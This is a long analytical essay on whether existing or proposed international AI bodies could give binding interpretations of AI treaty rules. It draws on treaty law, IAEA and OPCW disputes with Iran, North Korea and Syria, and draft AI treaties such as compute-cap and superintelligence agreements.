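# Could an international AI body interpret binding rules? The existing and proposed bodies assessed

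## What interpreting a binding rule means

A body interprets a binding rule when it states what the rule means and the governments under the rule have to accept its answer. This power is different from research, testing and discussion, which make up most of the work of existing and proposed international bodies on artificial intelligence (AI). The United Nations has a scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue among governments. A group of countries runs a network of national institutes that test AI models. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 states, has written a convention on AI, and China has sponsored a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Governments and researchers have proposed more bodies, many of them modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear plants.

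A binding norm is a rule that those under it are legally obliged to follow. Between states, it usually takes the form of a treaty duty. Some treaty duties on AI would be AI constraints, meaning rules that apply to AI systems everywhere, regardless of local law or custom. Local customization is the freedom of a country, community or company to adapt how a system behaves within those constraints, such as its manners or the subjects it avoids. The two are compatible in principle, but problems arise when somebody has to decide where a constraint ends.

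### The test dispute

Every legal text leaves some doubt about its scope. *Article 31*, a chapter in a commentary on treaty law, treats this as unavoidable and adds that nobody can apply a rule without first interpreting it. A worldwide constraint probably leaves more doubt than most texts, because governments with very different politics will all sign only general wording.

A hypothetical case shows why interpreting a binding rule is difficult. A treaty bars AI systems from covertly manipulating users' political opinions. One member (the ordering state) orders chatbots to answer election questions only from an official list of sources, and another (the complaining state) says this breaks the treaty.

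The ordering state has a decent case. It published the order, so nothing about it is secret. It wants to keep wrong polling dates and invented scandals out of the chatbot's answers, and choosing reliable sources looks like ordinary local customization. The complaining state replies that voters who question a chatbot do not read the official gazette. They see a confident answer, and if the list of sources omits the opposition's newspapers, the answer steers them without their noticing.

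The two governments could agree on every fact and still disagree about what the treaty means. They could dispute whether "covertly" refers to what the public could find out or to what the user sees on the screen, and whether leaving things out counts as manipulation. It is also unclear whose conduct counts, since the treaty restricts AI systems and here a government gave the order.

### Five ways a body could respond

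The mildest response is advice, which nobody is obliged to follow. The usual model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). *International AI Institutions*, a 2023 literature review of proposals for new AI bodies, quotes the IPCC's motto as "policy-relevant and yet policy-neutral, never policy-prescriptive". An adviser on the test dispute would report what researchers know about chatbots and political opinion, and might list options, such as a notice telling users that the sources are limited. The advice would not settle whether the ordering state has broken the treaty.

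Finding facts goes further into the particular case. IAEA inspectors do this for nuclear material. In Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), Jianyun Huang, a lawyer at Sun Yat-sen University, lists their methods as on-site inspections, design verification and environmental sampling. Inspectors in the test dispute might ask the chatbots a few thousand election questions and record which outlets the answers draw on, which ones the list omits, and whether users see any notice. This takes some interpretation, because deciding that a notice is worth recording presupposes a view about what "covertly" means. The inspectors would then report what they observed, without ruling on the treaty.

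A body can also recommend an interpretation. In the 1920s, the members of the international commission that ran the River Oder disagreed about how far its powers extended along two tributaries. Poland wanted them to end at its frontier, while the other members wanted them to extend to the point where each river stopped being navigable, even inside Poland. The dispute went first to conciliation, where a League of Nations technical committee could offer an opinion (International Water Law Project, *Case Relating to the Territorial Jurisdiction of the International Commission of the River Oder*). Expert committees under human rights treaties do something similar today. In the test dispute, a committee would write that "covertly" covers any limit on sources that the chatbot does not disclose to the user, but the ordering state could disregard that interpretation.

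An authoritative interpretation is a statement of a rule's meaning that those bound by the rule must accept. Under the former North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), a commission of the three governments could interpret a provision, and the tribunals that heard investors' claims had to follow its interpretation. A body with such a power over the invented treaty could announce, for all members, that an undisclosed limit on sources is covert manipulation. Somebody would still have to examine the actual list and chatbots to decide whether the ordering state had broken the rule.

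That last step belongs to a court or arbitrator deciding a dispute. The Oder quarrel ended this way in 1929, when the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), ruled against Poland. In the test dispute, the judges would rule on whether this order breaks the treaty, and a losing state would have to change its conduct. But a judgment is narrower than an authoritative interpretation. Under article 59 of the ICJ's Statute, a decision binds only the parties to the case, and only for that case. The judgment would not bind a third state with a similar list, though that state's lawyers would presumably read it carefully.

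### The rules for reading a treaty

Whoever interprets a treaty has to follow the method in articles 31 to 33 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). The convention has been in force since 27 January 1980, and a United Nations treaty record lists 119 parties. Articles 31 and 32 also apply as customary international law, so they bind states that never joined the convention, such as the United States.

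Under article 31, an interpreter reads a treaty's terms in good faith, according to their ordinary meaning, in context, and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. The context includes the preamble and annexes. If the preamble of the invented treaty referred to a user's right to know who is trying to influence them, it would support judging "covertly" by what the user sees. A preamble about each state's duty to keep its elections honest would support the other side's reading. A word can also have a special meaning if someone shows that the parties intended it.

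Article 32 lets the interpreter use the drafting records to confirm a reading, or to settle one when article 31 leaves the meaning obscure or leads to a manifestly absurd result. If delegates had proposed a ban on official source lists and then dropped it, the ordering state would quote that debate. Under article 33, each authenticated version of the treaty carries equal authority unless the parties agree otherwise. If the versions differ and the other rules of interpretation don't resolve the difference, the interpreter takes the meaning that best reconciles them. Such differences could arise over "manipulate", which may be hard to translate.

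Article 27 also bears directly on local customization. A state cannot use its own law to excuse a failure to perform a treaty, so "our election code requires the list" is no defence. The election code may still count as evidence of how that state understands the treaty. The International Law Commission's *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties* (2018), thirteen conclusions with commentary by the UN's expert body on international law, draws this distinction in response to a NAFTA panel that had refused to look at national laws at all.

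### When the parties interpret their own treaty

The parties to a treaty can later agree on how to interpret or apply it, and article 31(3)(a) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires interpreters to take that agreement into account. The International Law Commission calls such agreements "authentic means of interpretation". They carry considerable authority because they come from the parties, but interpreters weigh them alongside the treaty's text, context and purpose, and the agreements do not automatically override these. The parties can make their interpretation binding if they wish, and the Commission gives NAFTA as an example.

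The agreement needs no particular form, but it must be about what the treaty means. In 1999 Hong Kong's Court of Final Appeal considered a booklet that recorded the "common view" of British and Chinese officials on immigration, and did not accept it as an agreement interpreting the two countries' Joint Declaration on Hong Kong. A tribunal hearing a claim by Canadian cattle producers against the United States found too little evidence of a later agreement among the three NAFTA governments, but held that the same evidence showed a common practice, which counts under article 31(3)(b).

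A decision of a Conference of the Parties (the regular meeting of all states bound by a treaty) can also be such an agreement. According to the conclusions, which the UN General Assembly annexed to a resolution of the same title (2018), the decision counts so far as it expresses agreement in substance about what the treaty means. A decision adopted by consensus can qualify, but consensus does not by itself show that the parties agree on the meaning. Many decisions only offer practical options and do not settle how to read the treaty. AI companies' conduct does not count as practice under the treaty, though it may help in assessing what states do. If every major developer began to label restricted answers, that alone would not change the legal meaning of "covertly".

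Joint interpretation has a serious weakness in the test dispute because it requires all the parties to agree. The ordering state is a party, so it can block any reading that would put its own list in breach. A reading adopted by the other parties alone would be at most a supplementary means of interpretation under article 32. To prevent one state from blocking a reading, the treaty itself would have to give the power to interpret it to a majority of the parties or to someone else.

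The parties also cannot turn a change to the treaty into an interpretation by calling it one. Lawyers presume that a later agreement interprets the treaty and does not amend it, and according to the UN General Assembly text, amendment through practice has not been generally accepted. If the members wanted to ban official source lists outright, and the existing words could not be read that way, they would have to amend the treaty. Under article 40 of the Vienna Convention, an amendment does not bind a party that declines to join it, unless the treaty provides otherwise.

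### Jaworzina: who holds the power

The classic statement on authoritative interpretation comes from a border dispute between Poland and Czechoslovakia. Both claimed the district of Spisz after the First World War, and in July 1920 they agreed to let the victorious powers divide it. The Conference of Ambassadors, acting for those powers, drew the line on 28 July. Poland later maintained that the decision had left the frontier open around Jaworzina, and in November 1922 the Conference's president agreed in a letter. The League of Nations asked the Permanent Court of International Justice whether that part of the frontier was still open.

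In its *Avis consultatif No 8* of December 1923, the Permanent Court of International Justice did not accept the letter as an authoritative interpretation, even though the letter came from the people who made the decision and an old Latin maxim gives the interpretation of a law to its maker. The judges held that the right to give such an interpretation belongs only to whoever "has power to modify or suppress" the rule. The Conference lost that power when it finished its task, and had admitted in 1921 that it could not revoke its earlier decision. The judges compared the Conference to an arbitrator, who cannot interpret an award after giving it unless the parties expressly agree.

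Authorship, then, is not enough. A panel of scientists that drafted an AI constraint word for word would gain no right to interpret it. Nor would a summit that adopted the text and dispersed. But the exception for express agreement matters just as much, because the states that can change a treaty can also appoint someone to interpret it. (The principle was one ground among several. The judges also relied on the plain wording of the 1920 decision, on its maps, and on the two years that had passed before the letter.)

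The same case shows that states can divide such powers finely. A delimitation commission could mark out the line on the ground by majority vote, and its decisions bound both countries. But it could only propose changes to the line for the sake of local people to the Conference, which had to decide unanimously. An AI body could likewise make binding decisions on the wording of a notice to users but only propose what counts as manipulation.

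The opinion was advisory, but the League's Council adopted it eleven days later, and the final protocols followed in May 1924. It probably helped that both governments had told the Council they wanted an impartial legal opinion.

All of this depends on state consent. Under article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates no duties for an outside state without its consent, and article 35 requires the state to accept those duties expressly and in writing. A treaty rule can also bind outside states as custom, but this is not a quick solution for a new technology. A state may accept an interpreter in advance by joining a treaty that names one, and that interpreter may later rule against it, but a state cannot become subject to an interpreter it never accepted.

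### Five questions for every body

These rules suggest what to ask of any body that might interpret an AI constraint.

1. Is there a binding norm to interpret? Without one, even the finest interpretation obliges nobody. Some norms bind only loosely. In civil aviation, as Völkerrechtsblog describes, a state that departs from the international standards has to notify the aviation organization of the difference. Under a rule of that kind, the ordering state could register its source list as a difference and go on using it.

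2. Does a text empower the body to interpret the norm? The obvious place to look is the dispute clause, the treaty article on who settles disagreements about the treaty's meaning, and how. A separate power like that of the NAFTA commission would also do. An organization that applies its own founding treaty every day contributes something to that treaty's meaning through its practice, but this is much less than a power to bind.

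3. Who may bring a question? A clause open only to states leaves out the ordering state's voters and the companies that run the chatbots, who may have the most at stake. One proposal that *International AI Institutions* describes, by Gutierrez, includes an arbitration board where AI developers as well as member states could complain.

4. Whom does the answer bind, and how does it reach AI developers? A treaty ordinarily binds states, and a company follows it because national law tells the company to. In the test dispute, a ruling against the source list would therefore have to pass through the legislature or the courts of the state that had just lost. Trade offers another route. Trager and others, in the same review, propose barriers against countries that fail to meet international AI standards, which would give developers a commercial reason to care.

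5. Is the body independent and expert enough to be believed? Members of an expert treaty body, as the International Law Commission defines it, serve in a personal capacity and not as delegates of their governments. For the test dispute they would need to know treaty law, and they would also need to recognize a slanted chatbot when they saw one. Few people can do both. If the ordering state can plausibly call the members biased or ignorant, it has an excuse to ignore them, even where the treaty makes their answer binding.

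## How the nuclear and chemical weapons agencies interpret their agreements

The IAEA works with three sets of binding rules. The first is its founding treaty, the Statute of 1956. The second is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, which forbids all but five of its members from having nuclear weapons. Each member under this ban must also conclude a safeguards agreement, the third set of rules. This is a treaty with the IAEA that lets inspectors check that nobody is diverting nuclear material to weapons. Disputes about meaning are handled differently under each of the three.

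Under article XVII of the IAEA Statute, a dispute about the Statute's interpretation that negotiation does not settle goes to the International Court of Justice (ICJ), unless the parties choose another method. With the UN General Assembly's permission, the 35-government Board of Governors and the General Conference of all members can each ask the ICJ for an advisory opinion, a non-binding answer to a legal question.

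None of the NPT's eleven articles gives a court, a committee or the IAEA the job of interpreting the treaty. Article III only obliges states to accept safeguards "as set forth in an agreement to be negotiated" (quoted in the preamble of the IAEA's *Standard Text of an Agreement*), so the agency's authority over a country comes mainly from that second agreement. Commentators often confuse the two agreements. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, writes that the agency found Iran in violation of the NPT, but strictly speaking, the agency's Board found a breach of Iran's safeguards agreement.

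The safeguards agreements have a dispute clause. They follow a template, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known as INFCIRC/153. Under this clause, the state and the agency first consult about any question of interpretation. The state may ask the Board to discuss the question and may take part. If that fails, the dispute can go to three arbitrators. Each side picks one, those two pick a chairman, and the tribunal's decision binds both sides. *Safeguards Non-Compliance and the Utility of Arbitration under Safeguards Agreements* (Fisher and Mayhew, 2023) reviewed the clause's history and found that nobody had ever used it.

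### What the Board can decide

The arbitrators cannot hear the most important kind of dispute, one over a Board finding about possible diversion. When governments negotiated the template, they debated whether a tribunal should be able to review such findings and decided that it should not. Paragraph 22, the arbitration clause, therefore excludes findings that the Board makes under paragraph 19, which are final within the agreement.

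Under Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute, inspectors determine whether a state is complying and report any non-compliance to the Director General, who sends the report to the Board. The Board calls on the state to remedy any non-compliance "which it finds to have occurred", and reports the non-compliance to the members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. The Board decides by a simple majority of those voting. A state under investigation may have a seat and a vote on the Board, but it has no veto. In the test dispute, by contrast, the ordering state can veto a joint interpretation of the treaty by its parties.

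The agency's own penalties are mild. The Board can cut off assistance and ask for equipment back, and the General Conference can suspend a persistent violator's rights by a two-thirds vote. The founders wrote these rules expecting the agency itself to supply nuclear material, and the article still refers to "recipient" states. The penalties therefore give a country that gets its nuclear technology elsewhere little to lose.

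Paragraph 19 also lets the Board report a state without showing that it diverted anything, if the agency "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion". Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, traces this wording to the negotiators' worry that inspectors would almost never find a bomb. A similar phrase elsewhere in the template covers diversion "for purposes unknown". But the Board has to consider how much assurance the inspections have provided and give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it.

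Paragraph 18 probably comes closest to a power of binding interpretation. If the Board decides that an action by the state, such as opening a building, is "essential and urgent" for verification, it can call for that action without delay, even while a dispute about the agreement is pending. The state must comply before the dispute is settled, and Carlson treats refusal as a serious breach in itself.

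The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is one of the two parties to every ordinary safeguards agreement, so it has a stake in how the agreement is interpreted. Its staff may not take instructions from any government, which helps keep their measurements independent. But the Board of Governors decides whether those measurements show a breach, and its members are governments.

### Undefined terms

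The IAEA Statute does not define "non-compliance", and the word does not appear in the NPT or INFCIRC/153. Negotiators removed a mention of compliance from a draft of INFCIRC/153's paragraph 19 after long consultations. Carlson argues that the term means a material breach, one that goes to the purpose of the agreement, because a lesser breach would not deserve the Security Council's attention. Fisher and Mayhew are more comfortable without a definition. They point out that inability to verify would be too broad a test, since it would also cover war zones, where inspectors can't safely verify much.

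The Board has decided case by case what counts as non-compliance. In the cases of South Korea (2004) and Egypt (from 2005), both states had failed to declare nuclear material or activities. The Board considered these breaches very serious but did not find non-compliance. Carlson attributes the failures to poor training and weak regulators, and the Board could be satisfied that there had been no diversion. That may be the right result, but it means two states can break the same reporting duty and receive different legal findings, depending on how the Board's 35 member governments read the surrounding facts.

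The term "diversion" shows how much can depend on this kind of interpretation. The agency's 2001 glossary described it as the undeclared removal of *declared* material from a safeguarded facility. Carlson thinks this is much too narrow, because a state could escape the rule by never declaring its material. He argues from the ordinary sense of the word, the phrase "required to be safeguarded" in paragraph 19, the purpose of the NPT and the drafting history, which is roughly the Vienna Convention's method. The Board's practice also supports him, since it had already acted on a wider reading against Iraq in 1991 and North Korea in 1993.

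### North Korea, 1993

North Korea's safeguards agreement entered into force in April 1992. Inspections that year found discrepancies in what it had declared, and the agency suspected that two undeclared sites at Yongbyon held nuclear waste that would explain them. The agency asked for a special inspection, a visit beyond the routine ones. North Korea replied that the sites were military and unrelated to the agreement.

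This was a real disagreement about the treaty's scope. Special inspections had a firm basis in the template, but their use at sites a state had never declared was largely untested. The only recent example was Romania, whose new government had invited the agency in 1992 to investigate what the Ceaușescu regime had hidden. On 25 February 1993 the Board used the language of paragraph 18 to declare access to the Yongbyon sites essential and urgent. On 12 March North Korea announced it would leave the NPT.

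The Board found non-compliance on 1 April, by 28 votes to 2 with 4 abstentions, and reported the case to the Security Council. The Council's Resolution 825 of 11 May called on North Korea to comply but imposed no sanctions. China, which could have vetoed it, abstained. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June and kept the two sites closed to the inspectors.

The Board's legal interpretation prevailed, and few lawyers now doubt that a special inspection can cover an undeclared site. But the inspectors were not let in, and the agency has not demanded a special inspection since. Fisher and Mayhew describe the power to demand one as deeply politicized and worry that disuse is weakening it.

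### Iran and modified Code 3.1

Iran's dispute with the agency over Code 3.1 is more purely about interpretation, because the two sides agreed on nearly all the facts. Iran's safeguards agreement, published in the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement Between Iran and the Agency* (1974), entered into force on 15 May 1974. Separate "subsidiary arrangements" set out the detailed rules. One of these, Code 3.1, sets when a state must give the agency the design of a new nuclear facility. The 1976 version required this at least 180 days before nuclear material arrived, while a version that the Board approved in 1992 requires it as soon as the state decides to build.

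The difference is several years of warning. Under the old rule, a state could legally finish most of an enrichment plant before telling anybody.

Iran accepted the modified code in February 2003. In March 2007, after a round of Security Council sanctions, it announced that it was returning to the old version, arguing that its parliament had never ratified the new one. The agency answered that Iran could not drop the code on its own, because article 39 of the safeguards agreement allows changes to the subsidiary arrangements only if both sides agree. The safeguards agreement also has no provision for suspending the code.

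The agency seems to have had the better argument. If changing a rule requires both parties' agreement, reversing the change should too, and a state's domestic procedures rarely excuse it under international law. But in March 2009 the agency's legal adviser told the Board that, although Iran's conduct was inconsistent with the subsidiary arrangements, it was difficult to call this alone a breach of the safeguards agreement.

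The question became urgent that September, when Iran disclosed an enrichment plant under construction at Fordow, near Qom. The disclosure was early under Iran's reading, since no nuclear material had arrived, but years late under the agency's. On 27 November 2009, the Board sided with the agency by 25 votes to 3, with 6 abstentions, and urged Iran to apply the modified code. Iran applied it under the 2015 nuclear deal with world powers, which limited its nuclear program in return for sanctions relief, but stopped again in February 2021.

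Three arbitrators could probably have settled the dispute over article 39. It concerned the article's meaning and did not depend on any finding about diversion, so the exclusion in paragraph 22 need not have applied. Neither Iran nor the agency asked for arbitration. Fisher and Mayhew suggest that an agency might generally hesitate because taking a state to arbitration and losing would damage its credibility well beyond the one case. Iran also had little reason to ask, since it could follow its own reading and bear the criticism while the matter stayed open.

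### The findings against Iran

On 24 September 2005 the Board voted 22 to 1, with 12 abstentions, to find that Iran's many past failures to report nuclear work constituted non-compliance. Russia and China abstained. The resolution postponed reporting the matter to the Security Council. On 4 February 2006 the Board voted 27 to 3, with 5 abstentions, to report it, and this time Russia and China voted in favor.

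The Security Council then gave Iran a new obligation, which no interpreter could have done. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Council required Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and imposed sanctions when Iran did not. The safeguards agreement contains no duty to stop enriching uranium. The Council created that duty under its own powers in the UN Charter, in addition to the obligations that the Board had found Iran to have broken.

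The 2015 deal suspended these resolutions. The United States left the deal in 2018. The agency spent years asking Iran to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites, and on 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in non-compliance, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon did too. Iran suspended its cooperation with the agency and closed the damaged sites to inspectors.

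The Board did not report to the Security Council until fifteen months after its finding of non-compliance. Article XII.C provides that the Board "shall" report non-compliance, and Carlson reads this as an obligation once the Board has made its finding, but the article sets no deadline. The Board treats the finding and the report as separate decisions, and The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC* describes the second resolution as a requirement. Ynetnews' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026) reported that in June 2026, between the two resolutions, the Board demanded access and an account of the enriched uranium but did not make a referral. The delay may be good diplomacy, but it also shows the Board interpreting "shall", a fairly plain word, flexibly and in a way that suits its members, without any court reviewing the result.

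The Board finally referred Iran on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against. Russia, China and Iran said in a joint statement that the decision "lacks a legal basis" and risked politicizing a technical matter. Iran's ambassador added that safe access to the sites was "materially impossible" after the strikes.

That last argument deserves more attention than it has had. Paragraph 76(d) of the template covers unusual circumstances that limit access, and it requires the state and the agency to arrange promptly for the inspectors to do their work some other way. Carlson gives a major safety problem as an example and notes that nobody had invoked the paragraph by 2022. A bombed enrichment plant must be close to what the drafters had in mind. But the paragraph allows only a temporary limit, and by September 2026 the sites had been closed for over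 a year. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) quotes a joint Western statement, according to which the Director General, Rafael Grossi, has repeatedly said that no technical reason now prevents access. On the facts available, Iran's excuse looks weak, though an arbitrator might still have wanted to hear evidence about unexploded bombs.

The case also led to a second dispute over interpretation, at the Security Council. In 2025 France, Britain and Germany accused Iran of violating the nuclear deal, and they say this restored all the earlier UN sanctions. Russia and China say the sanctions ended under the deal itself. On 17 September 2026 the two countries vetoed an extension for the experts who monitored the sanctions, although 11 members voted for it. Russia's delegation argued that Resolution 2231, which had endorsed the deal, expired on 18 October 2025 and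 left no legal basis even for holding the meeting, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*. Under the principle of the Jaworzina opinion, only the Council can authoritatively interpret its own resolutions. Its permanent members hold opposite views on this one, so UN members disagree about whether the sanctions are in force.

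Grossi told the Council on 27 October that access was "Iran's legal obligation", but Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) called the referral largely symbolic because of the two vetoes. In a 13 November report, the agency asked Iran for "incremental steps" (Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). On 19 November, the Board heard that the only inspections in the past quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant.

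### The chemical weapons agency and its 2018 vote

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose dispute article is less strict than the IAEA's. Article XIV, reproduced on the legal site Lewik, requires states that disagree about the convention's meaning to consult each other and seek a peaceful way of their choice to settle the dispute. They can go to the ICJ only "by mutual consent". The Executive Council, a smaller group of member governments, may offer its help and recommend a time limit. The Conference of the States Parties considers questions that arise from disputes and can give tasks to other organs. Both bodies may request an advisory opinion from the ICJ, again with the General Assembly's permission.

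Article XIV does not make anyone's interpretation binding on a state that objects. The OPCW made its most important interpretation outside that article, by voting on what its own staff were allowed to do.

During the Syrian civil war, OPCW teams established whether attackers had used chemical weapons but did not identify the attackers. A joint investigation with the UN named those responsible until Russia vetoed its renewal in late 2017. Britain and other governments then called a special session of the Conference, which decided on 27 June 2018, by 82 votes to 24, that the OPCW's staff should identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria.

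The Chemical Weapons Convention does not mention identifying who used chemical weapons. Supporters of adding this task relied on article VIII, which lets the Conference take decisions on any matter within the convention's scope and act to promote its object and purpose. Russia argued that this was a new power, which would need an amendment, and that it intruded on the Security Council's role. Whether the change required an amendment decided the outcome, because a Conference decision needs two-thirds of those voting, whereas a single negative vote can defeat an amendment to the convention's main text.

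Both sides had a reasonable argument. An organization that exists to stop the use of chemical weapons can hardly do so if its inspectors don't say who used them. But the drafters described the inspectors' duties in great detail and did not include identifying who used the weapons. The question was well suited to an advisory opinion, but the Conference never asked the ICJ for one. Russia still rejects the decision, but the investigators went to work. Their first report, in April 2020, held the Syrian air force responsible for three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in 2017. In April 2021 the Conference voted 87 to 15 to suspend some of Syria's rights and privileges, while stronger measures stalled in the Security Council, where Russia supported Syria.

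The 2018 decision widened what the staff could investigate but did not give them authority to define the convention's terms. They had little need for that authority in Syria, because nobody argued that dropping chlorine on a town was lawful. The decision also did not lead to an investigation in every case. The United States concluded in 2024 that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine, but Wasil wrote that November that no official OPCW investigation had followed. The OPCW can also carry out challenge inspections at twelve hours' notice, but no state has ever requested one.

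### Text, measurement and the Security Council

The agencies' legal texts allow a majority of governments to declare a state in breach over its objection, and the IAEA's texts exclude the central finding from arbitration. The texts also give a government that wants to cooperate a clear procedure to follow, as Romania did. But they do not make a state adopt the majority's interpretation. Iran, for example, has kept its own reading of Code 3.1, on and off, for nearly twenty years.

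The difference between 2006 and 2026 came mostly from the Security Council, where an ally's veto can help an outvoted government withstand a Board resolution for a long time. The Board used the same article of the Statute and had a comfortable majority both times. In 2006 Russia and China supported the referral, and sanctions followed within the year. In 2026 they opposed it, and by late November the Council had taken no action against Iran.

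Much of the Board's credibility comes from measurement. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60% before the 2025 strikes, enough for ten weapons if enriched further. Figures like these let governments that distrust each other argue about the same thing, but they also become outdated. The IAEA believes more than 200 kg remains at one site, but the Western powers said in November 2026 that the agency had lacked "continuity of knowledge" of the stockpile for a year and a half.

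Even good measurements may not settle a disagreement. Brundage observes in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* that hardly anyone doubted the agency's main conclusions about Iran, yet Iran was bombed anyway. The United States and Israel apparently disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon, which inspectors cannot measure. INFCIRC/153 partly avoids this problem by letting the Board act on missing material without knowing what it was taken for. An AI agency with the same design would have a harder time with the test dispute. Its inspectors could count the sources on the official list, but there would be no agreed number of omissions that counts as manipulation.

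## Proposals for an AI agency on the nuclear model

In 2023 OpenAI's leaders called for an international body like the IAEA to oversee advanced AI, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, supported the idea. In September 2026 a candidate to succeed Guterres repeated the call. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, admits that the 2023 calls came without a substantive proposal. Several people have since tried to supply one, as a law professor in Singapore had done two years before the 2023 calls. This section compares five of these designs by who would decide what the rules mean.

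*Weapons of Mass Disruption* (Chesterman, 2021), an early proposal, describes an International Artificial Intelligence Agency with a short list of worldwide "red lines". States would ban weapons that lack "meaningful human control" and AI systems that nobody could control or contain. They would also keep out any AI system that nobody can trace to an owner, operator or manufacturer.

In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organisation that would certify whole countries, as aviation and shipping bodies do. Belfield's proposed agency would instead monitor particular companies and data centers. Under a supporting treaty called the Secure Chips Agreement, members would export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries that meet the agency's safeguards, much as the NPT restricts nuclear exports.

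The other two designs are draft treaties. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would ban any AI system whose training takes more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a computer performs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses the same threshold. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of AI that is substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. In the MIRI draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition through an Executive Council, and a Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work.

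Neither treaty is close to adoption. *Taking control* (2023), by Miotti and Akash Wasil, planned for most of the major AI powers to sign within a year of Britain's AI summit in November 2023. That did not happen, and Scher and colleagues say the political will does not exist yet.

### Who defines the terms

Miotti's draft combines a numerical ban with a verbal one. The verbal ban covers human-level AI, superintelligence and "other forms of highly dangerous artificial intelligence systems", and the draft gives nobody the job of deciding what is highly dangerous. Its definition of AI is not much help, since it lists six alternatives that apply "together or separately". (Scher and colleagues have the same trouble. They admit that their own definition of AI may be too broad and needs work to exclude spellcheckers.)

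The parties to Miotti's treaty would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the 10²⁴ limit. A future agency would adjust the limit and could lift the ban altogether, but the draft only commits states to negotiate in good faith to create one. The annual conference has no stated voting rule, so it is unclear whether one state could block a change.

The MIRI draft defines superintelligence as AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No inspector can safely test for that ability. The draft therefore presumes that unauthorized development that breaks the training limits is an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended. The IAEA's safeguards agreements treat missing nuclear material in much the same way.

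The MIRI limits are 10²⁴ FLOP for training new models and 10²³ for further training of existing ones. Any training above 10²² FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The Technical Body's head, the Director-General, can change these limits immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it, and either of the Council's two founding members can block approval.

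The draft by Scher and colleagues restricts research because better algorithms can make an AI system more capable without extra computing. It has to describe this research in words, whereas some of its other rules can be written as numbers. Article VIII therefore requires the Technical Body's Research Controls division, which has a representative from each party, to "interpret and clarify" which research is restricted and which of that is prohibited outright. Parties must prevent prohibited research, so the division's classifications have legal effect. Governments, researchers and organizations can all put questions to the division. It may also change the categories, subject to a veto by any member of the Executive Council. This fits the Jaworzina opinion's principle that authority to interpret a rule belongs to whoever can change it.

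This design comes closest to a power of authoritative interpretation, but its main precedent is domestic. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made all information on certain nuclear subjects secret by default, and an American agency decides from day to day what those subjects cover. That agency acts for a single government, whereas the division has both American and Chinese representatives, and Article VIII has no rule for when they disagree.

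Chesterman and Belfield would let the meaning of the key terms develop more slowly. The agency Chesterman proposes would add safety standards to the red lines over time, as the IAEA did. The IAEA's standards are not binding, but governments rely on them when writing national law, and states turned some of them into treaties after Chernobyl in 1986. Chesterman also expects different political systems to answer many questions about transparency in their own way.

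Belfield starts with the national institutes that test AI models. If they agree on the best way to run a given test and their governments adopt it, the method becomes a standard. Governments would settle risk thresholds at AI summits, and an agency would eventually develop the safeguards and monitor compliance. Belfield expects this to take years or decades. The IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and the template for today's agreements came more than a decade after the agency's founding. An AI agency that grew this way would inherit its interpretation of the rules from the regulators who had already applied them. It would have weaker legal authority than the agency in the MIRI draft, but governments would perhaps accept it more easily.

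### Breaches, disputes and exits

Belfield's plan relies on one sanction, a ban on bulk imports of advanced AI chips by countries that do not meet the safeguards. Chips go out of date quickly, so a banned country could not rely on a stockpile for long. If it later complies, the participating states can reassess. In practice, the chip exporters would interpret the safeguards each time they approved or refused a sale. A country could object that they had misread a safeguard, but it would still depend on them for chips.

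Trager's organization would have a similar kind of influence. It would judge a country's regulation as a whole, so it could presumably refuse a certificate without ruling on the meaning of any one rule.

The MIRI draft has a much faster procedure. A party that suspects a breach notifies the other government, which must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and give an explanation within five days. If that fails, the Executive Council can adjudicate, and it may require extra monitoring, make a state give up hardware, or call for sanctions. But the draft requires consensus for all "proactive" Council decisions and does not define "proactive". If the term covers findings of breach, the United States and China can each block a finding against themselves, which a state before the IAEA's Board cannot do.

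Article XII goes further and lets a party take Protective Actions, ranging from cyber sabotage to military strikes, if it has "credible evidence" that someone is developing superintelligence in breach of the limits. Milder measures should normally come first, except in emergencies. The Council reviews the action afterward, so whichever government was ready to use force would be the first to interpret the treaty, and it might hold a veto over the review.

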